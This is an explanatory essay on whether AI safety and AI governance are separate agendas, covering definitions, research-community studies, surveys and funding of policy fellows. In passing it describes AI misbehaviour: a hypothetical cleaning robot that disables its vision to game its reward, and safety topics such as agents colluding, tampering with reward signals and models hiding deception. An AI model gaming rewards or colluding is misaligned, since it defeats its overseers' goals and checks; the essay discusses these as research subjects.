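# Are AI safety and AI governance separate agendas, and what is lost when one absorbs the other?

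## What do AI safety, alignment and AI governance mean, and how might they be separate?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make a system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and norms that determine who may build and use AI, under what conditions, and who is responsible for the results. AI ethics is a related research community that works mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems in use.

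In 2023, a public dispute arose over whether AI safety, alignment and governance are one agenda or several. Critics said that talk of human extinction was pushing discrimination, jobs and the sharing of AI's benefits out of policy. Others answered that governing a technology well requires knowing how to make it safe, and that making it safe requires rules that give someone a reason to do so. People on each side used the same words for different things. Strictly, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, which need not threaten the species. Social-impact priorities are aims for how a society shares AI's benefits and harms, including those involving jobs, discrimination, access, market power and rights.

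### Where the terms came from

Worry about machines escaping control is about as old as computing. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in a 1960 essay that the danger of machines becoming dominant grew closer as they became more capable. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, when researchers turned from speculation to decision theory and Bayesian reasoning.

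The best-known agenda for technical safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defines its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a negative side effect). It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess, which satisfies its formal goal but defeats the purpose (reward hacking). It might throw out someone's belongings because asking the owner every time is impractical (a failure of scalable oversight). It might experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration). It might also apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional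 shift).

Amodei and colleagues say almost nothing about extinction. They knew the argument about superintelligence but thought people could discuss accidents more precisely without it. They also wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but left all of it to others as a different class of problem. They limited their scope to a kind of engineering, which had its own drawbacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) paired three of the problems with real deployments and looked for what the technical categories had missed.

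David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks the term "AI safety" is broad partly for strategic reasons. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people worried about existential risk took up the term around 2015 and made their subject respectable by widening it to include such things as self-driving cars that don't crash. This worked, but it diluted the term, and people began using "existential safety" to counter that. Krueger's fellow research director at the institute called himself a safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger says "AI safety" has since drifted back towards the existential meaning while still covering a larger set of concerns. Readers of a policy document with "safety" in its title therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

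The meaning of "alignment" has also changed. It originally referred to one hard problem, how to build a system that a person could safely delegate to. Most AI researchers doubted that this problem existed until GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 could continue a pattern, such as a list of fruits with their French names, but it did not follow instructions. Making it a usable product required alignment techniques, and researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger's companion essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, separates several things that the word now covers. Intent alignment means that a system behaves as intended. Value alignment means that it acts in accordance with someone's values even when nobody has given an instruction. Assurance, the problem of telling whether either has succeeded, may be harder than both. Even a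 system perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit might not be good for anyone else, and whether it is good for them is not a technical question. Since the word covers so much, it is unsurprising that people classify alignment inconsistently. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they sometimes treat it as a third camp alongside ethics and safety, and sometimes as a subset of one of them.

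AI governance got its own research agenda two years after *Concrete Problems*. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assigns safety the technical questions of how people build AI, and governance the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. It describes four sources of catastrophic risk. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a tyranny very hard to dislodge. AI could upset the military balance and lead to war between great powers. Superhuman systems could fail to share human values. Competition could force everyone, step by step, to give up what they care about for power and wealth. Only the failure to share human values is an alignment problem, because the other three could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted.

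Dafoe also listed labour displacement and inequality among the challenges, but he states in his preface that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks. He was writing for people who put extreme stakes first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Lawyers had dealt with privacy and discrimination in software long before 2018, but the research field that took the name "AI governance" in Oxford began on the catastrophe side of the later dispute, so it would be odd to call it the opposite of safety.

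AI ethics has different origins. In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It addressed anxieties about automated decisions in employment, healthcare, education and policing. A full conference, then called FAT*, followed in February 2018 at New York University's law school, with more than 450 academics, policymakers and practitioners expected (ACM FAccT, 2018). It joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting. A second conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society, also dates from 2018.

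Through the 2010s the two groups could mostly ignore each other, but in the months after ChatGPT's release, existential risk became front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This attention drew a sharp reaction. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in October, attributed the fear of superintelligence to a "small but vocal group" of practitioners and academics, backed by a broader coalition in effective altruism. At the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, US vice-president Kamala Harris asked whether, when an abusive partner threatens a woman with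 explicit deepfakes, that is not "existential for her". Wang interprets the remark as challenging the summit's framing by asking whose safety was at issue.

### Two distinctions in one phrase

"Safety versus governance" conflates two distinctions, one between means and one between ends. The means can be technical, changing how a system works, or institutional, changing what people are allowed to do with it and who is liable if it goes wrong. The end can be to prevent a catastrophe or to improve AI's social impact. Either means can serve either end, which gives four kinds of work.

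| | Technical means | Institutional means |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing catastrophe** | Interpretability research that examines a model's inner workings for signs of deception | A law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), as California's SB 1047 would have been |
| **Improving social impact** | Testing a hiring model for racial or gender bias | An anti-discrimination law that binds employers who use such a model |

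California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required AI developers to guard against mass casualties and very large financial damage. The bill was governance just as any civil rights statute is, and it had the same purpose as a lot of laboratory research on AI safety.

Much of the confusion comes from comparing cells that lie diagonally across the table, which differ in both means and end. Someone who prefers discrimination law to interpretability, for example, might think that discrimination matters more than catastrophe, or merely that laws accomplish more than research. The standard description of the two communities also mixes means with ends on each side. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety as emphasizing robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk, and ethics as emphasizing fairness,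 accountability, transparency and immediate social impact. Robustness is a property of a machine, though, while existential risk is an outcome to avoid, and accountability is an arrangement among people.

The rows are less clearly separated than the columns. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, can help researchers find bias in a model's representations or identify the concepts the model uses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that ethics papers use autoencoders to find bias and safety papers use them to identify concepts, so the technique's row depends on the researcher's purpose. The row can also depend on scale. Police surveillance of one neighbourhood is a social-impact problem, but surveillance of a whole country by a government nobody can remove is the first item on Dafoe's list of catastrophes.

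### Which field contains which?

Governance looks like part of safety if safety means preventing harm by any means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI, by any method. This definition includes licensing schemes for models trained with a great deal of computing power, as well as work on bias, privacy or misinformation. They argue against two narrower uses of the term. Many researchers reserve "safety" for catastrophes from future systems, which moves bias and economic harm to the margins. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes governance proposals and most philosophical work because they don't use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its members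 read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts.

Even this generous definition leaves out parts of governance, as they acknowledge. It excludes questions of power and legitimacy, justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and the use of AI to improve political representation. Suppose a city hands its welfare decisions to a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. This reduces harm, but it leaves open the governance questions of whether the city had any right to do this without asking the people affected, and where a refused claimant can appeal.

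A looser version of the same view defines governance as all the non-technical work of reducing AI risk. People in the field do talk this way, usually with some embarrassment about defining a subject by what it isn't. The definition groups very different jobs together. The history of the atomic bomb might help someone planning for a state crash programme to build superintelligence, but it is less useful to someone trying to keep incomes from diverging as ordinary AI spreads through an economy. The argument for the broad definition is that the field is young, that nobody yet knows which of its problems will be most pressing, and that specialisation can wait until they do. That may justify a single label for now, but it is no reason to think the work forms one subject.

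AI governance can also contain AI safety. Dafoe's governance agenda has a chapter called "AI Safety," and he thought that building the right institutions was close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. If he was right, technical safety is one of the tasks of a good institution, which would give researchers time and money and keep laboratories from racing. The amount of governance required would then depend on a technical question, how much safety costs. Dafoe suggested that modest effort is enough if preventing catastrophe adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system. Between 10 and 100 percent, much depends on whether companies have the incentive to pay. Above 100 percent, the world may need unprecedented kinds of institutions.

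Yet a footnote to that chapter says that safety and governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work of building beneficial AI. The two statements are compatible, since a governance researcher may need a summary of another field. But the footnote sorts work only by the methods it uses, so bias testing would fall under safety and a frontier-model law under governance. People in the 2023 disputes used the words in nearly the opposite way.

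The subject matter of these fields seems better described as overlapping. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes safety, ethics and existential safety as partly overlapping. Critch and Krueger judged that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that some of its safety problems could still matter for human survival later. For example, a method that keeps today's autonomous cars from killing people might also work for far more capable systems, or it might stop working and leave a false sense of security. They classed fairness and accountability as mostly not safety problems, because an unfair decision need not physically endanger anyone. But they expected the ethics of governing AI to become a matter of survival if AI grew powerful enough, much as a badly run public institution can endanger the public.

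In a follow-up essay, Critch described governance as identifying and enforcing norms, which raises arguments about both safety and ethics because someone has to choose which norms to enforce. On this account, governance is the process of choosing among competing safety and ethics priorities, rather than a separate set of problems. The research literature fits this account fairly well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers from both the safety and ethics communities treat weak governance as a risk, with ethics papers focusing mainly on liability and accountability and safety papers on technical reliability over a system's whole life.

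People who work on overlapping subjects can still be political rivals. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to existential risk from AI, wants an international response that halts or strictly limits AI development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms, wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. The investor Marc Andreessen wants faster growth and regards regulators as an obstacle. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each manifesto's story narrows the range of policies its believers can take seriously.

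MIRI and DAIR disagree about nearly everything except that AI needs governing, and Andreessen is the only one of the three who opposes governance. This is evidence against the slogan. If the safety and ethics camps are rivals, they disagree about what governance is for. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison uses only one text per camp, and manifestos show people at their furthest apart.

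### Three senses of "separate"

Two agendas may be separate in their problems, their communities or their policy demands, and they can be separate in one of these ways without being separate in the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar division when they ask what could be bridged between safety and ethics, but they use worldviews instead of policy demands. Policy demands are easier to check than worldviews because they can be traced in bills and budgets.

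AI ethics and AI safety papers address partly overlapping problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that some topics appeared almost only in ethics papers, such as the lack of recourse against automated decisions and the management of workers by algorithm. Others appeared almost only in safety papers, such as collusion between AI agents and mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with an objective of its own. Both kinds of paper address misleading benchmarks, opaque models and malicious use.

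Researchers in both fields work on learning human values and building them into systems, but they could do so for years with separate conferences, separate funders and little knowledge of each other's results. How separate they actually are is an empirical question. Separation isn't clearly a fault, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that merging the communities might be undesirable, since a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry worth keeping.

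Wang gives the clearest contrast in policy demands. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for limits on data use, independent audits and protection from discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. In SB 1047, safety meant preventing mass casualties. A model could meet either demand and fail the other. The demands are still compatible, since a legislature could enact both, but they compete when money or legislative time runs short, or when one side's rules get in the way of the other's aims.

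One agenda can also absorb another by taking over its institutions, vocabulary or budget, so that the absorbed agenda survives only where it serves the other. This can look like harmony. Critch's essay gives a mild example on the safety side. He scored areas of AI research out of ten for their helpfulness to existential safety, giving fairness in machine learning a 6 and preference learning, a standard alignment topic, a 1. His reason for the higher score was that fairness research shows companies can meet a public demand on their technology, which strengthens the case for governing AI. This argument supports fairness research but doesn't consider the harm to someone whom a biased model refuses a loan. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and offered them to researchers who had already chosen existential safety as their goal, so they do no damage as career advice. But a foundation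 that funded the whole field and followed the same scores would pay for fairness research only as far as it helped humanity survive.

The Blueprint shows the opposite tendency. As Wang describes it, the document used "safety" to mean keeping risk acceptable under a technology's standard operating conditions. A regulator who worked from that definition alone would catch a catastrophic danger if it showed up in ordinary use, but could easily miss one that depended on a malicious user or on a system acting in ways nobody had tested. The drafters may not have taken the word from anyone, though. Engineers had used "safety" in that sense for generations, and by Krueger's account, people worried about extinction borrowed the word around 2015 for its respectability.

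## How far apart are the research communities?

Co-authorship gives the most direct evidence of how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and one covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. The other two, FAccT and AIES (the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society), cover ethics.

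Roytburg and Miller searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". In a trial run, 41 percent of the papers matched by safety terms and 56 percent of those matched by ethics terms were irrelevant, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. By this score, 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 were purely ethics and 609 were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

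### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of co-author pairs who belong to the same group. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1 percent. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were between two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. If two groups of roughly equal size paired off at random, about half of their collaborations would be within a group, so 83.1 percent is well above chance.

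It is harder to tell how much of the excess reflects a real preference for one's own side, because the same papers determine both authors' labels and the co-authorship links between them. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also shifts both their labels toward safety, so the measure would show some homophily even if authors had no such preference.

Many authors also work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller score 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed, 27 percent as purely safety and 22 percent as purely ethics. Yet they describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be quite right, because the network contains links between the two groups, and someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have shared a paper with someone whose papers are all pure ethics. The three percentages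 are also exactly consistent with only two groups, with no third for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If so, many collaborations "within" a group may join people who have each worked on both subjects. However, a single fairness paper containing a word like "testing" or "validation", both of which are on the safety list, might be enough to label an author mixed.

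Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between authors. If Ana has co-written a paper with Ben, and Ben has co-written one with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. The table gives the percentage of author pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
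| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the researchers and left the network unchanged. With shuffled labels, 21.5 percent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9 percent in the real data. The shortfall is real, but it partly reflects a difference between the two communities, since safety researchers are tightly connected to one another and ethics researchers only loosely. Within five steps, two ethics researchers are less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

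*Mind the Gap!* claims that a handful of people hold the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of them. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent, so the divide explains less than two percentage points of it. Academic networks tend to have hubs, such as professors with many students, and most short chains run through them however the authors are grouped. The fragility that Roytburg and Miller report isn't specific to the divide either. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 percent fell from 58 percent to zero. They take this as a sign that the exchange between the fields is tenuous, but the share also fell to zero with the shuffled labels.

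The homophily and distance figures therefore support a modest version of the claim, that people in each field co-author mainly with each other and that the two fields are somewhat further apart than expected by chance. The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out the preprints and forum posts where a lot of safety work appears. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because citations are a noisy signal. *What holds AI safety together*, another study of co-authorship, made the same choice, partly because a citation can be friendly or hostile. But co-authorship data don't capture exchanges between people who read and answer each other's work without writing a paper together.

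### Whether the papers discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that kind of exchange in the two fields' papers. They compared 1,775 ethics papers, all those published at AIES and FAccT since 2018, with 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they drew the safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They assessed each paper for engagement, meaning how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Combining these two measures gives four modes.

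| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Stays within its own field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Covers both fields' concerns but not their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and builds something joint | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Argues against the other field's framing | 32 |

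There were too many papers (3,500) for people to read closely, so a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each one and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration, with supporting quotations and reasons. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. The scale has no midpoint so that the model could not default to a middle score in unclear cases.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's verdicts by scoring the papers themselves. They scored the 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random papers from those classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly weak. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed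 their own if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

The counts of rare papers are therefore uncertain. The check covered only 100 of more than 3,300 disengaged papers. If the model had misclassified one in fifty of all the disengaged papers, there would be 67 more rare papers besides the 163 it found, though the 95.4 percent figure would barely change.

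Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scoring behind their 95.4 percent figure can only detect that a paper doesn't deal with them. Someone who writes about making an image classifier robust to noisy data has no particular reason to bring up FAccT, so leaving it out is not a refusal. The model's scoring instructions were also strict. An ethics paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique, scored the minimum for engagement unless it addressed safety as a field. It is hard to know whether 95 percent is unusual without figures for some other pair of neighbouring fields.

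About 40 percent of safety papers mention ethics, and 25 percent of ethics papers mention safety, though most of these mentions are superficial. Ethics papers are over four times as likely to be confrontational (26 papers against 6). Some argue that worries about losing control assume machines that work far better than those in use, and others that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm. Safety papers are about twice as likely to treat the two fields as coexisting or to try to bridge them. Even so, only 32 papers in the whole collection are confrontational. The public quarrel of 2023 is rarely visible in the research literature, although it may be much more visible on social media and in forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study.

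The two fields engage with each other most often over values. About 31 percent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers tend to take a safety method, such as training a model to predict what people prefer, and discuss whose preferences it should learn. The confrontational papers express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with technical robustness, but none of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers do.

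### Which problems they share

Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers account for nearly all the work on the lack of recourse, the management of workers by algorithm, the collection of personal data without consent, the unequal effects of climate damage, and the gap between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is. They also involve affected communities in design, which safety papers almost never do. Safety papers are almost alone in discussing problems such as outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signal, systems that improve themselves, and language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Only safety researchers try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives.

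These lists make the fields look more like their reputations than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper up to three risks and counted how often each risk came up. On the safety list, poor modelling choices came up 282 times, AI-assisted cyberattacks 40 times and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times. On the ethics list, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, while job loss, wage polarisation and mass unemployment together came up 15 times. Most safety research is engineering that does not deal with catastrophes, and the two main ethics conferences have published very little about work. Labour economists publish elsewhere, but this leaves neither community as a natural home for research on who gains from AI.

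Where the fields do share a problem, they usually want different things from solving it.

| Shared problem | What ethics papers examine | What safety papers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Whether a person can understand and act on the explanation for a decision | Whether researchers can understand, monitor and control the model's behaviour |
| Misleading benchmarks | Fairness and equitable outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
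| Conditions that differ from the training data | Whether the system stays fair | Whether the system keeps working |
| Undisclosed training data | Accountability, copyright and abusive content | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and answerable | Whether the system stays reliable throughout its life |

The last row matters most for the relation between safety and governance. Both fields think countries coordinate too little, but they develop different tools because they have different purposes. Ethics researchers want someone to answer for harm, so they develop audits and standard documents that describe a model or its data. Safety researchers want to prevent failure, so they develop risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A system can serve one purpose without serving the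 other. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, could be highly reliable but leave the rare injured patient with nobody to sue, or it could fail every week despite perfect liability rules. Similarly, ethics researchers discuss open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, in connection with accountability, while safety researchers discuss them mainly as an opportunity for misuse.

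Safety researchers also care about public oversight. Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discuss how overseers could get the knowledge and legal authority they need, for instance through independent audits and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss this too, so ethics researchers who engage with safety research raise oversight mostly when they are arguing against that research.

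Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two literatures have also become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They measured this with a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They caution that some of the similarity may come from researchers now writing with AI tools, which make everyone's prose sound the same.

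The two bibliometric studies describe a gap between safety and ethics, but they don't measure the distance between safety and governance because neither treats governance researchers as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics terms includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation". In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, governance papers fall on both sides. Many come from the two ethics conferences, and others come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose work the study counts as safety. A paper on licensing frontier models could therefore count as ethics in one study and safety in the other.

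### What the researchers think

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) does treat governance researchers as a group. It surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (psychology, human-computer interaction and other social science), 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy. The technical researchers collaborated outside their own area significantly less than the governance and sociotechnical researchers, who did not differ from each other. But 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

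Bo and colleagues also asked people to rate four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction. On average, respondents rated biased decisions and extinction above the other two. The disciplines did not differ significantly on the size of the risks, but governance researchers thought the four harms had already begun to a greater extent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. If the two camps were divided mainly by whether they fear extinction or discrimination, they should have rated the size of those risks differently.

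The researchers did disagree about evidence. Sociotechnical researchers believed more strongly than technical researchers that studies of real people were more useful than computational tests for understanding these risks. Some of the technical researchers' reasons were good. Companies update models faster than anyone can run a trial, and interviewees from other disciplines also complained that many existing experiments with people are badly designed. Other reasons had more to do with habit and status. One technical researcher thought interviews might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". Money also matters. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI after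 losing a grant.

The survey probably makes the communities look closer than they are. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which covers both fields. A researcher who despises the other side is unlikely to go. Even there, agreement between the two sides was limited. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought that attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

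### What separation costs and what it protects

Nobody has measured whether separate research leads to worse AI systems or worse policy, so both sides rely on arguments and examples. One drawback, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about, is that researchers in one field rediscover concepts and tools from the other without citing them. Bo and colleagues describe a similar problem in uplift studies, which test how much AI improves people's ability to do things such as carry out a difficult laboratory task. The researchers who run these studies admit that they struggle to make the tasks realistic, but they rarely draw on the work of human-computer interaction specialists, who have long studied that problem.

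Researchers in explainable AI earlier built methods for showing how a model reached a decision, assuming that people who could see this would make better decisions with the model. Others tested the methods on people only later, and found that explanations could make users trust a system too much. Bo and colleagues fear that safety research will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

Problems that span both fields can also be neglected. A safeguard that one community wants may do harm that only the other would look for. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Studying systematically how such safeguards interact and who bears the harm requires both kinds of expertise. Interactions among many AI systems are another neglected subject. Safety researchers worry that systems which are each safe alone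 could fail or collude together, and ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components will share the same flaws. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found six papers on the subject from across the two fields.

These drawbacks give researchers good reason to read each other's work, but weaker reason to merge the fields. Researchers who stay out of the quarrel can get on with technical work, and doing so can protect their funding when one side becomes politically toxic. Confrontation is also useful, because critics who depend on a field for jobs and grants will find it harder to ask whose evidence it accepts and who funds it. Separate communities can also confirm each other's findings. Researchers on both sides have concluded that popular tests of AI systems often fail to measure what they are supposed to, and that conclusion is more credible because people with different training and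 motives reached it.

A merger would also be unequal if the interviewee was right about where the money is. Bo and colleagues call one likely result "human-washing", in which safety researchers add a few human participants to a study because reviewers expect it, without the skill or time to learn anything from them. The methods brought by ethics and social science would then be reduced to a checklist item. Roytburg and Miller, who want the two fields to become one discipline, propose joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Such a rule would lower the homophily figure, but it wouldn't by itself determine which field's questions the papers addressed.

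## Has existential risk captured the governance debate?

A governance researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues thought that the safety groups had money and presence. Some critics go further and say that the money bought the agenda. The fullest version of the charge is O’Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025 by a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. O'Sullivan doesn't set his argument out formally, but it has four steps:

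1. Rich funders and AI firms pay for researchers, think tanks and government staff.
2. Those people define the problem of AI as a future catastrophe.
3. Governments neglect rules that would bind firms now, such as limits on the automated monitoring of workers.
4. The leading firms gain, because they escape such rules and because they come to look like the only people who can avert the catastrophe.

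He grants that thinking about superintelligence clarified some questions of control and long-term risk. But he thinks the idea spread because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power", rather than because experts broadly agreed it was the most urgent problem.

Capture means that a group's money, staff or access, more than its arguments, decides what people discuss. Funding alone can't prove it, because every cause with a budget, including civil rights, pays people to argue for it. If money explains the attention to existential risk, politicians with a funded adviser should treat catastrophe differently from similar politicians without one, and interest should fade when the funder falls out of favour. If arguments or events explain it, people with no tie to the funders should also become concerned, and concern should rise after incidents rather than after grants. Another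 test is whether AI companies pay to defeat the agenda, since companies don't usually do that to an agenda they profit from.

### Who pays for the people

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress away from "more immediate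 rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently. Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, lets them and the host offices choose each other, and then pays them for a year or two. He said it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on issues other than extinction risk, such as auditing AI tools for equity, and one helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

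This is a good reply to the suggestion that a billionaire tells fellows what to say, but the capture argument doesn't need anyone to give instructions. An office short of expertise will take free help, and the help it can get depends on what donors will fund. If donors pay for people who worry about dangerous models and nobody pays for people who know about warehouse algorithms, the office will hear more about dangerous models even if every fellow is neutral.

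The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has tried to show the influence in a particular case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out that Heinrich took a fellow, Max Katz, in 2022 and later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, which they say demonstrates a direct channel of influence. It does demonstrate access, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived, and a senator already interested in AI would be likely both to want a fellow and to be chosen to lead that work. Nobody seems to have compared the bills and speeches of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't, which would be much better evidence than one senator's career.

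Horizon has since grown. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Examiner quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, who has argued that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have a stake, and who described them as the AI industry's staffers.

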